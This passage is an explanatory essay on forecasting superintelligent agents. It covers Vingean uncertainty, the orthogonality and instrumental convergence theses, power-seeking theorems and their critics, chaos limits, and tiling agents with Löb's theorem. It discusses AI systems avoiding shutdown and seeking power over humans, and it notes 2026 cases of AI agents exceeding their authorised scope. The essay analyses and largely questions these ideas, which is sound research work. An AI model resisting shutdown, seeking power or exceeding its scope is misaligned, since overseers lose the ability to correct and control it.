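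Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the same idea in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can't predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 17, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They say a stronger player knows more truths about the possible games of chess, though even Stockfish knows only some of them. So when a stronger player makes a surprising move, a weaker one learns that the rules have a consequence she hadn't seen. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected this to be a standard idea in computer science and were surprised that it wasn't.

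### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the lesson to AI systems that act in the world. The smarter such systems are, they argue, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will get where they are steering. Chess makes this look simpler than it is. Everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win, its past games show how strong it is, and good moves are enough to beat a human. Outside chess, a forecaster has to establish three things for herself:

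- that the agent has the relevant skill;
- that skill can secure the result;
- what the agent's goal is.

The evidence of skill has to come mainly from results. Yudkowsky couldn't recognise Kasparov's superiority from his moves, and a person watching a superintelligence would be even less able to judge its individual decisions. Suppose the club player thinks she is equally likely to be facing Deep Blue or RandomBlue. She gives both the same probability of making any move, so seeing a move doesn't by itself help her work out which one she is playing. If her opponent plays the apparent blunder from the table, she should think there is about a 48% chance that it really loses. She will find out more only when the consequences appear, perhaps when she loses her queen.

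A small number of results can also mislead. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won the first three games of a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* after the second game and posted it during the third. He drew lessons from how AlphaGo won, in games that looked even to human observers until it came out ahead. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note saying that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated what he had written. AlphaGo was still the stronger player and won the match 4–1, but its first two wins had not shown how reliable its skill was.

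The skill also has to be in the right domain. Kasparov's chess rating doesn't predict how well he cooks, and the friend who drives confidently to the airport may get lost in another city. Even within chess, a rating is an average. The blogger apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a story in which a character describes a difference in rating as a summary of many small differences in skill. Most of these favor the higher-rated player, but not all, and the summary depends on which positions are likely to come up. Apriiori also notes that a move chess engines consider inferior can work well against an unprepared opponent. A forecast from past results is most reliable when the new situation resembles the old ones.

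No amount of skill can secure some results. If Kasparov bets on red at a fair roulette table, his intelligence doesn't improve his chances. If he takes over a chess game in which he is a queen down against another grandmaster, he will probably lose, although he may lose more slowly than Mr. G would. The passenger can predict that the drive will end at the airport without knowing where it began, but he has to assume that a route exists, so his forecast fails if the only bridge to the airport has collapsed.

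An equally skilled opponent can have the same effect as a collapsed bridge. Two copies of Stockfish usually draw from the normal starting position, and knowing that each is brilliant and plays to win doesn't help anyone predict a winner. As *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out, even Stockfish couldn't beat a person who had memorised the whole tree of possible chess games, though nobody could do that.

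When skill and luck both matter, a forecaster can often choose to predict a result that depends less on luck. Suppose a backgammon player wins 55% of her games against an opponent. A prediction that she will win the next game has a 45% chance of being wrong. If they play 101 games, she has about an 84% chance of winning more than half of them, and over 1,001 games the chance is above 99.9%. Similarly, a passenger can be more confident of reaching the airport in time for his flight than of reaching it by some earlier time.

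The goal is often the hardest thing to establish. In losing chess, a variant in which each player tries to get rid of all their pieces, a master gives away her queen as soon as she can. A spectator who thinks this is ordinary chess will take each sacrifice as a sign of a brilliant plan and grow more confident that she is about to deliver checkmate. He reasons the same way as the club player does about Deep Blue, and he is right to respect the master's skill, but he is mistaken about her goal.

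Forecasters can sometimes infer an agent's goal from its past actions. Arbital suggests finding a compact description of the consequences of those actions, then predicting similar consequences in future. A neighbour who has seen a man leave with a fishing rod every Saturday and return with trout can infer that he wants to catch fish. But more than one goal may fit the same record. If the man goes to the lake to be alone and fishes only because he is there, the neighbour will wrongly expect him to accept an invitation to a fishing party.

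Dennett's account of patterns makes this problem harder. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones each interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations broadly agree and both predict her behavior well, and each man treats his misses as noise. But they disagree about some cases, including whether she will take her own life. Dennett argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs. Whether or not he is right, a forecaster can't assume that an interpretation with a good record will be right in the most important case.

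Knowing the goal is also not enough to predict the side effects of pursuing it. The passenger can predict that he will catch his flight, but not whether his friend will get a speeding ticket on the way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes this point about a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. We could predict that it would succeed, but not the harmful side effects of its actions, and we would struggle to stop it because we wouldn't know what it would do next.

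The more skilled an agent is, the more a mistake about its goal undermines a prediction of the result. A beginner secretly trying to lose at chess might accidentally beat another beginner, and a spectator who expected him to win would be right by luck. A master trying to lose to a beginner would almost never win. A superintelligence is by definition skilled in nearly every intellectual domain, so a forecaster who was wrong about its goal would seldom be right by luck.

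## Forecasts that hold when the goal is unknown

The club player can forecast that Deep Blue will beat her because she knows it is trying to win, but we may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

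Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An accountant can use the same skill to run a charity or to embezzle from it. Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. But if the thesis is broadly right, a forecaster can infer very little about what a mind wants from the fact that it is superintelligent.

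Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives. One is to look at its designers. If they can give the system a goal of their choice and make that goal stable, anyone who knows what they want can predict what the system will pursue. The prediction is only as reliable as their engineering.

Another way to predict a superintelligence's behavior is to look at the mind it came from. If engineers copied a devoted father's brain in fine detail and enhanced the copy until it was superintelligent, it might still care about his daughter. Bostrom cautions that the copying or enhancement could corrupt the original motives.

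Neither approach fits today's language models neatly. Developers train these models and can't simply write in a goal. The models learn from human text, but they aren't copies of anyone's brain.

Bostrom's remaining approach does not require the forecaster to know the final goal, because some things may be useful to a superintelligence whatever it wants. Similarly, a stranger at a railway station will probably want to know which platform her train leaves from, wherever she is going. Bostrom thinks this approach works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

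### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would probably have certain basic drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom credits Omohundro's pioneering work but thinks the word "drive" misleadingly suggests a psychological urge. For example, nobody would say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing keeps them out of trouble whatever else they want.

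In his own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, Bostrom argues that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such means, with exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it would usually help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
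| Keeping the same final goals | Its future self will still pursue them | Others would trust it more if it adopted a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Thinking better | It will make better decisions | It can get reliable advice from an expert |
| Better technology | It can get more from the same materials | Development would cost more than it saved |
| More resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Collecting them would cost too much |

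Even a modest goal might lead an agent to collect resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

These forecasts are general. Bostrom stresses that a superintelligence with convergent instrumental goals may still be hard to predict, because it could pursue them in ways that would never occur to people. A forecaster might correctly expect it to seek more energy without knowing whether it would build solar panels or exploit an undiscovered physical effect.

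*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses such means in terms of power. Its central hypothesis is that sufficiently strategic and intelligent agents will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. If such agents were capable enough, people could end up permanently disempowered. Whether the hypothesis holds "by default" depends on how many of an agent's possible goals would favour seeking power.

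### Counting goals on a small tree

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to room A, and the right path leads to a hall with doors to rooms B, C and D. The robot will stay for good in whichever room it enters. We know that it will go to its favourite room, but not which room that is.

There are 24 ways to rank four rooms from best to worst. Room A comes first in six of them, and B, C or D comes first in the other 18. The robot therefore goes right under three quarters of the possible rankings, although none of them includes a preference for having more doors to choose from.

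We can reach the same conclusion without listing the rankings. Any ranking that sends the robot left must have A at the top, and swapping A and B turns it into one that sends the robot right. Each ranking that favours left produces a different ranking that favours right, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right. Swapping A with C or D produces two more rankings that favour right, which is why the count is three to one.

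If entering room A means being switched off, three quarters of the rankings lead the robot to stay out, even though it places no special value on survival.

Alex Turner, who later proposed the predictability test, proved a general version of this result with Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They gave each state a numerical reward instead of a rank, then considered every way of reshuffling those rewards among the states. An action "tends to" be optimal if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many reshufflings favour it as favour the alternative.

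For example, suppose one room is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing. There are four ways to place the 10, and three of them favour going right. If three rooms are worth 1 and the fourth is worth nothing, going right is better when A is the worthless room, and otherwise the two paths are equally good. In both cases, more reshufflings favour right than left.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a position, roughly as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. If the reward for each room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot can expect 0.5 on the left path and 0.75 in the hall, where it can choose the best of three rooms. Going right therefore gives it more power in this sense.

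The theorem has been applied to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual scoring ignored. In one position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going another way. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes make it better to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof is about *optimal policies*, rules for acting that always lead to the highest possible reward, whereas real AI systems make mistakes. It also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in, as in chess but not poker. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but leave that to future work.

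The agent must also care about the future. If the robot only cared about its next step, it would compare the left path with the hall and ignore the rooms beyond, so neither would have an advantage. The version of the theorem that best fits the fork applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one. This is easy to check when comparing one room with three, but many real choices lack such a clear structure. Even where the theorem applies, gaining power first can be worse than pursuing the goal directly. Turner and colleagues give an example where this is true for most rewards.

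The theorem does not prove that an agent will take anything from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand whether or when seeking power, as they define it, leads an agent to disempower others.

### Useful to have, but worth the trouble?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to the agent. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Gallow also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery.

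One objection is that a superintelligence could get money or technology so easily that it would have little reason not to. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about its desires. This seems right about some costs but not others. A superintelligence that could earn a million pounds in a second would lose very little time by doing so, whatever its goals, but it might still object to how it had to earn the money.

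Gallow then assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random. Under this assumption, no outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy them, and learning how much it wants one outcome gives no information about how much it wants another. He lets it care about what it does along the way as well as the final result. For example, a superintelligence that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to pause to seize more computers.

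Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each have a certain outcome, and a third leads to one of two other outcomes with equal probability. If the agent's desires for the four outcomes follow the same bell curve, it will choose the gamble about 30% of the time and each of the certain actions about 35% of the time. The gamble's value is the average of two desires, so it is less likely to be extremely high.

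This bias doesn't clearly favour the means on Bostrom's list, and Gallow thinks it may work against some of them. An agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance than doing nothing.

Gallow finds two further biases when an agent makes a series of choices: one towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and one towards actions that give it more choices later, such as going right at the fork. He does not think having more choices is the same as having more power, resources or safety, though they may coincide in particular cases. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

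Defenders of convergence can reply that looking only at single choices leaves out the main reason for wanting resources, which is what an agent can do with them later. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger's tastes would still expect her to prefer £20 in cash to a £20 voucher for a hat shop. This is a fair reply, and Gallow's own result about later choices supports it. But his point about how much an agent would sacrifice for resources still stands, because the stranger's preference for cash doesn't imply that she would queue for three hours to exchange the voucher for it.

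### How far an agent would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) similarly distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue, and he also asks how far it would go. He hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster must show that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence falls well short of showing this.

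Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do without wanting to control anybody. An agent that wanted to save the whales, for example, would have a reason to stay switched on. He adds Gallow's point that getting rid of people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. This objection does not affect the proof, because Turner and colleagues present the link to resources as a conjecture, but it does count against citing the theorem as proof that AI systems would take over.

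Another objection is that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace room A at the fork with 300 rooms in which the robot does nothing but count sheep. If it ranks every room separately, its favourite will be a sheep room in 300 out of 303 cases, so about 99% of rankings will now send it left. Thorstad calls a harmless region of this kind Dreamland. If such a region would attract most agents, developers could make them safe by building one. But if an agent would see the sheep rooms as much the same, we can infer little about where it will go from the number of rooms, or from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

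A defender of the theorem could count only the differences that an agent might plausibly care about. The futures in which the agent keeps running probably differ from one another in more of these ways than the futures in which it is switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with the idea that a sophisticated agent would see through Dreamland. However, deciding which differences count requires some knowledge of what agents tend to want, and this kind of forecast was appealing because it seemed to need none.

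Thorstad's remaining objection is that agents do not get their goals by reshuffling. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reshufflings will favour a crime. But he is no more likely to commit one because the list is longer. In the same way, most reshufflings of an AI system's rewards might favour avoiding shutdown, even though its training made such rewards very unlikely.

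Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, which makes some reshufflings more likely than others, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is largely about how well training works. Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. He expects such failures to become rarer in more capable systems with broader training.

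As evidence, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan, but weaker evidence about how it would behave during a long task, because a model that can state a rule may still break it.

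### When power cannot be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case for convergence. He also assumes that an agent's goals are random, but he defines power as the range of outcomes the agent can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. His agents maximise expected utility, so they weight how much they value each outcome by how likely it is.

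Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to take a path that allows everything another path does and something else as well. If the path improves the agent's control over outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. A robot that goes right at the fork can no longer reach room A, so going right does not allow everything that going left does. In such cases, where the larger set of options covers the smaller one only after some relabelling, Tarsney proves in general only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

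Gallow objects that "power is useful" can become true by definition, and is then no more interesting than the claim that free birthday candles are useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results about power have consequences. For example, an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept a small enough loss or risk to reach it. His results also cover some items on Bostrom's list, such as survival. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which would lead to roughly the same outcome as its death, and it has other options as well.

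Most real choices add some options and remove others, so there may be no answer to which of two paths gives an agent more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
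|---|---|---|
| Either of two outcomes | 100% | 80% |
| One particular outcome | 50% | 60% |

An agent that is easy to please would rather rule out the bad outcome than improve the good one, and an agent that is hard to please has the opposite preference. We can't tell which choice a random agent is more likely to make without knowing how common each kind is. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will prefer.

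The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for it, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about an agent with a good chance of overpowering everyone than about one with many strong rivals. For an agent with such rivals, seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other things.

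An agent can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting its result only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

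He also leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals. They might have a strong aversion to seizing power, or goals close enough to human ones that their power would do no harm. But he points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be alarming. This is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that 50% is the right estimate.

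In 2026, there were cases of AI agents exceeding their authorised scope. These loosely fit the idea of instrumental convergence, since the information or access the agents gained could serve many different goals. But this fit, found afterwards, is weak evidence for the idea, because the forecast was so broad that almost anything useful the agents obtained would have fitted it, and it did not specify how often agents would exceed their scope.

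### Limits that bind every mind

We can make some forecasts without knowing a mind's goals, because they concern things that no mind can do. For example, nothing travels faster than light, and the nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away. A superintelligence that launched a probe today could not get it there within four years, whatever its intelligence or goals.

This also limits how fast any agent can gather resources. Bostrom expects a superintelligence without rivals to spread from its home planet in a growing sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light. At a constant speed, doubling the time makes the sphere's volume eight times as large, so an agent that at first doubled its resources every year could not do so forever. Eventually, the accelerating expansion of the universe would put everything the agent had not yet reached beyond its range. The prediction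 that an agent would try to spread relies on instrumental convergence, but the upper limit on its speed does not.

Chaos also limits what any mind can predict, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. AI Impacts uses the weather as an example. Detailed simulations are fairly accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and time of year.

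Much more precise measurements extend a forecast only modestly. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times as precise by about twenty. Quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure the starting conditions, so this improvement can't continue indefinitely.

A superintelligence could therefore probably not tell a couple in January whether it will rain on their wedding day in August. But it could tell them how often it rains in August, as could anyone with the local records. For many chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable long after particular events stop being predictable. AI Impacts thinks a superintelligence could still be better than people at working out the statistics, but neither could recover the detail lost to chaos.

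In some chaotic systems, even the statistics are unreliable. They may change unpredictably over time, or the system may settle into one of several different patterns depending on how it started. AI Impacts notes that some regularities can hold even then, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is spread across movements of different sizes.

These limits can help a forecaster predict a superintelligence. If it ran a farm, it couldn't plan next year's harvest around a particular storm, because it couldn't know when the storm would come. The forecaster might therefore expect a superintelligence that cared about the harvest to prepare for storms in general, perhaps with better drainage or a reserve of grain.

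Chaos may also make people harder to control. AI Impacts reports that single neurons and small networks of them sometimes behave chaotically. If this makes some human reactions unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. How much chaos in neurons affects what people do is still unknown.

However, an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. A gardener who doesn't know when it will next hail can still put her tomatoes in a greenhouse. Chaos rules out control over every detail of the world, but a superintelligence might still secure the results it cared about most.

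## Reasoning about a stronger agent from its design

A forecaster who knows neither an agent's record nor its goal may still be able to read its program. Suppose a program sorts lists of names. A competent programmer can prove that its output will always be in alphabetical order, even though nobody could write down the output for every possible list. Her proof covers every list because it is about how the program works, and she doesn't have to run the program or sort as fast as it does.

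Engineers already use formal logic where a mistake could kill people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) gives autopilot software as an example, but Soares and Fallenstein expect minds to be much harder to verify. Existing methods could check that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would have far more freedom and could devise strategies nobody had anticipated.

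### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

An AI system has the same problem as the programmer if it designs a more capable successor or rewrites its own code. Under Vinge's Principle, it can't know exactly what the successor will do, so it has to reason more abstractly. Alignment theorists call this *Vingean reflection*. In *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that systems able to improve themselves may far surpass human intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the effects of such a system would depend entirely on how well the original version reasoned about its changes.

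In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who studied how it searched through possible games and so reached a well-founded belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. He adds that a chess player does something similar when she decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, but she wouldn't bother if she expected her further thoughts to aim at losing.

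Arbital expresses the constraint as a logical rule that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, meaning phrases such as "for every". The original system, or parent, may prove that for every action the successor takes, the successor first showed that action to be safe. The parent may not rely on knowing which actions those will be. Similarly, a hospital manager can let a new doctor prescribe drugs without knowing what the doctor will prescribe, on condition that a pharmacist checks every prescription.

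### A parent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to formalize this rule. A *tiling agent* approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

The parent agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning it will either achieve the parent's goal or change nothing important. The parent writes its proofs in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the parent considers building a child agent that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The child may be much faster, so it may find proofs the parent never would.

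Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove that it is safe. The natural proof has three lines.

1. The child will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the child takes will be safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the child's design. For example, it might verify that the child's motors can't move until a proof checker has accepted a proof. Line 3 is the conclusion the parent needs, but it can't prove line 2 in *T*, even though it relies on *T* for all its own decisions.

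In symbols, □φ means "*T* proves φ", the arrow means "if … then", and ∀*a* means "for every action *a*". The three lines become:

1. ∀*a* (Takes(*a*) → □Safe(*a*))
2. ∀*a* (□Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*))
3. ∀*a* (Takes(*a*) → Safe(*a*))

### Why the parent cannot prove line 2

The obstacle is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. It implies that *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when *T* can already prove φ.

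Suppose the child could flood a valley, and that this would be a disaster. If *T* proved line 2, it would prove in particular that if *T* proves that flooding the valley is safe, then flooding the valley is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that flooding the valley is safe. The same would hold for every other action, so the parent and child would both have permission to do anything. Adding line 2 to *T* as a new axiom would not help, because the theorem applies to the enlarged system too.

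The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself and says "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Kurt Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic. If *T* proved *L*, it would also prove that it had proved *L*, and together these would give it a proof of φ. So *T* can show that if it proves *L*, it proves φ. Suppose *T* can also show that if it proves φ, then φ is true. Then it can conclude that if it proves *L*, φ is true. This is what *L* says, so *T* has proved *L*, and φ follows.

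Each line below is something *T* can prove, if it can prove line 5.

1. *L* ↔ (□*L* → φ), from the way we built *L*
2. □*L* → □(□*L* → φ), because a proof of *L* gives a proof of what *L* says
3. □*L* → □□*L*, because *T* can check its own proofs
4. □*L* → □φ, from lines 2 and 3
5. □φ → φ, the assumption that *T*'s proof of φ would be trustworthy
6. □*L* → φ, from lines 4 and 5
7. *L*, because line 6 is what *L* says
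8. □*L*, because *T* has just proved *L*
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that *T* can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If the child showed the parent a proof that some action was safe, the parent could check each step and accept the conclusion. But to approve the child this way, the parent would have to see every proof the child would ever act on. That would amount to a list of the child's actions, which the parent can't have if the child is to be smarter.

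### Ways around the obstacle

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axioms that whatever *T* proves is true. A parent that uses *T*₁ can trust a child that uses *T*, and a parent that uses *T*₂, built from *T*₁ in the same way, can trust a child that uses *T*₁. But each child uses a weaker system than its parent, so a family that starts with *T*₁₀₀ can have only a hundred generations of descendants. The last descendant uses *T* and can't approve a successor that also uses *T*. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending sequence of levels is finite.

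Each generation can also prove less mathematics than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster and new ones grow in their place. Every strategy eventually kills the hydra. The standard axioms for whole numbers are enough to prove this for a hydra of any given height, but not for all heights at once. The added axioms of *T*₁ make the general proof possible. So a parent could be sure of beating every hydra but build a child that could never be sure of it, even though the system is supposed to be improving itself.

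Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way to avoid this decline using an endless chain of equally strong systems, each of which accepts the next system's proofs but not its own. The simplest version fails because the first system can prove that anything it proves is also provable in the second. It therefore accepts its own proofs too, and Löb's theorem applies.

To prevent this, they add a condition. Logicians can encode every proof as a number. System *n* accepts the proofs of system *n* + 1 unless *n* encodes a proof that set theory contradicts itself. Mathematicians are confident that no such number exists, so every system does accept the proofs of the next. However, the first system proves that such a number exists. An agent that reasoned with this system could trust its successors, but it would also have to believe that set theory is inconsistent.

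Another method uses an unspecified whole number *k*. When a child proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent accepts that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. Someone outside the system knows that *k* can be as large as we like, so the chain of successors can be as long as we need. The agent knows nothing about *k*, and it is unclear what *k* would mean to it. Both methods show that an agent can approve a successor of equal logical strength, but they have drawbacks that nobody would want to accept. Neither was meant as a realistic design for a mind.

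The agent might not have to show that its own logic is trustworthy. Löb's theorem limits what *T* can prove about itself, but people can have good reasons for trusting *T* that are not proofs in *T*. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that any change a system makes to itself should carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. If these proofs were examined by a separate checker that the system could not alter, people would need to decide only once whether to trust the checker's logic.

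A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, is interested in a similar compromise, in which the learning algorithm would have some "fixed meta level" but the AI it produced could still become very powerful. The commenter thinks the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but would be more excited about research that avoids the extra difficulty. A fixed part limits how far a system can improve. It also has to stay fixed, and a superintelligence might find a way to change it.

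Some critics doubt that the obstacle from Löb's theorem matters in practice. No method can answer every question about what programs will do, yet programmers routinely prove useful facts about the programs they write. The critics want to see why Löb's theorem would cause more trouble than this limit does.

Defenders reply that a mind which rewrote itself a billion times would need extraordinary confidence in each change. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the mind should expect about a thousand disasters. For a 99% chance of avoiding any, the risk from each change would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion. One defender knows of no way other than formal proof to reach such confidence in most cases. This is a good argument for high standards, but designers can't formally prove that a system is safe if they can't state precisely what "safe"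 means.

### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities might not need line 2. Soares and Fallenstein note that many of the logical obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability. But in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self.

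The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which roughly means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would be in. The first result is about an agent that chooses a single plan covering every situation it might meet. For any plan that involves modifying itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no modification. If an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, the second plan is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

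Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything its later self will do. A powerful agent couldn't realistically make one enormous calculation in advance and would have to do some new thinking in each situation. So they also consider an agent that makes one decision at a time.

Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and must then choose again. It knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it pressed green the first time, red is the better choice now. An agent that expected to settle for red in this way would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent won't want to modify itself if they assume such problems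 never arise, but they call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

They then try the more modest assumption that the agent expects its later self's best choice to turn out at least as well as any choice the agent could force on it now. Similarly, a traveller might not book a restaurant a month ahead because, although she doesn't know where she will want to eat, she expects to choose better on the evening.

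*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, considers what happens if this expectation is slightly wrong. If it is off by at most ε, the agent can overestimate the benefit of modifying itself by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow. The agent can fully trust its later self only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications together as the agent learns.

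Demski and colleagues hope that such results will eventually help people decide when to trust AI systems, but say they are a long way from offering much practical advice. One difficulty is that a parent in these models knows how its successor makes decisions, whereas developers who train a neural network can read every number in it but don't get a rule like line 1 from which to start a proof.

### Forecasting a calculation before it finishes

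Most reasoning about complicated systems falls short of proof, so it would help to have reliable probabilities for facts a reasoner hasn't had time to work out, such as whether a chess move loses. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein listed how to assign such probabilities as an open problem.

Two years later, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) proposed an answer in *Logical Induction*. Their method works like a betting market on mathematical claims, including claims about what programs will print. Each day, the algorithm prices contracts that pay £1 if a claim is true, so a price of 70p means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves some claims and refutes others.

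The traders in this market are all the programs that run reasonably fast, in a precise technical sense. The prices must prevent any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An algorithm that sets such prices is called a *logical inductor*, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists.

Suppose we have an endless list of programs, each of which will eventually print 0 or 1. The later programs take so long that the thousandth would not finish before the Sun burned out. In the long run 90% of them print 1, and no fast trader can find a pattern in the exceptions. If the price of "this program prints 1" stayed at 30p, a trader who kept buying would make an average of 60p per contract. The price therefore has to approach 90p as the market moves down the list, even though the market may reach each program long before that program finishes.

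If all the programs on the list provably print 1, the price approaches £1, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to have found yet. In both cases, a forecaster with little computing time makes good predictions about much longer calculations. She learns from how similar questions have turned out, as a doctor may give a sound prognosis without following every cell.

A logical inductor also has some of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for *T*. If it learns that it will later be more than 80% sure of a claim, it becomes at least about 80% sure now, even if it doesn't know how it will reach that view.

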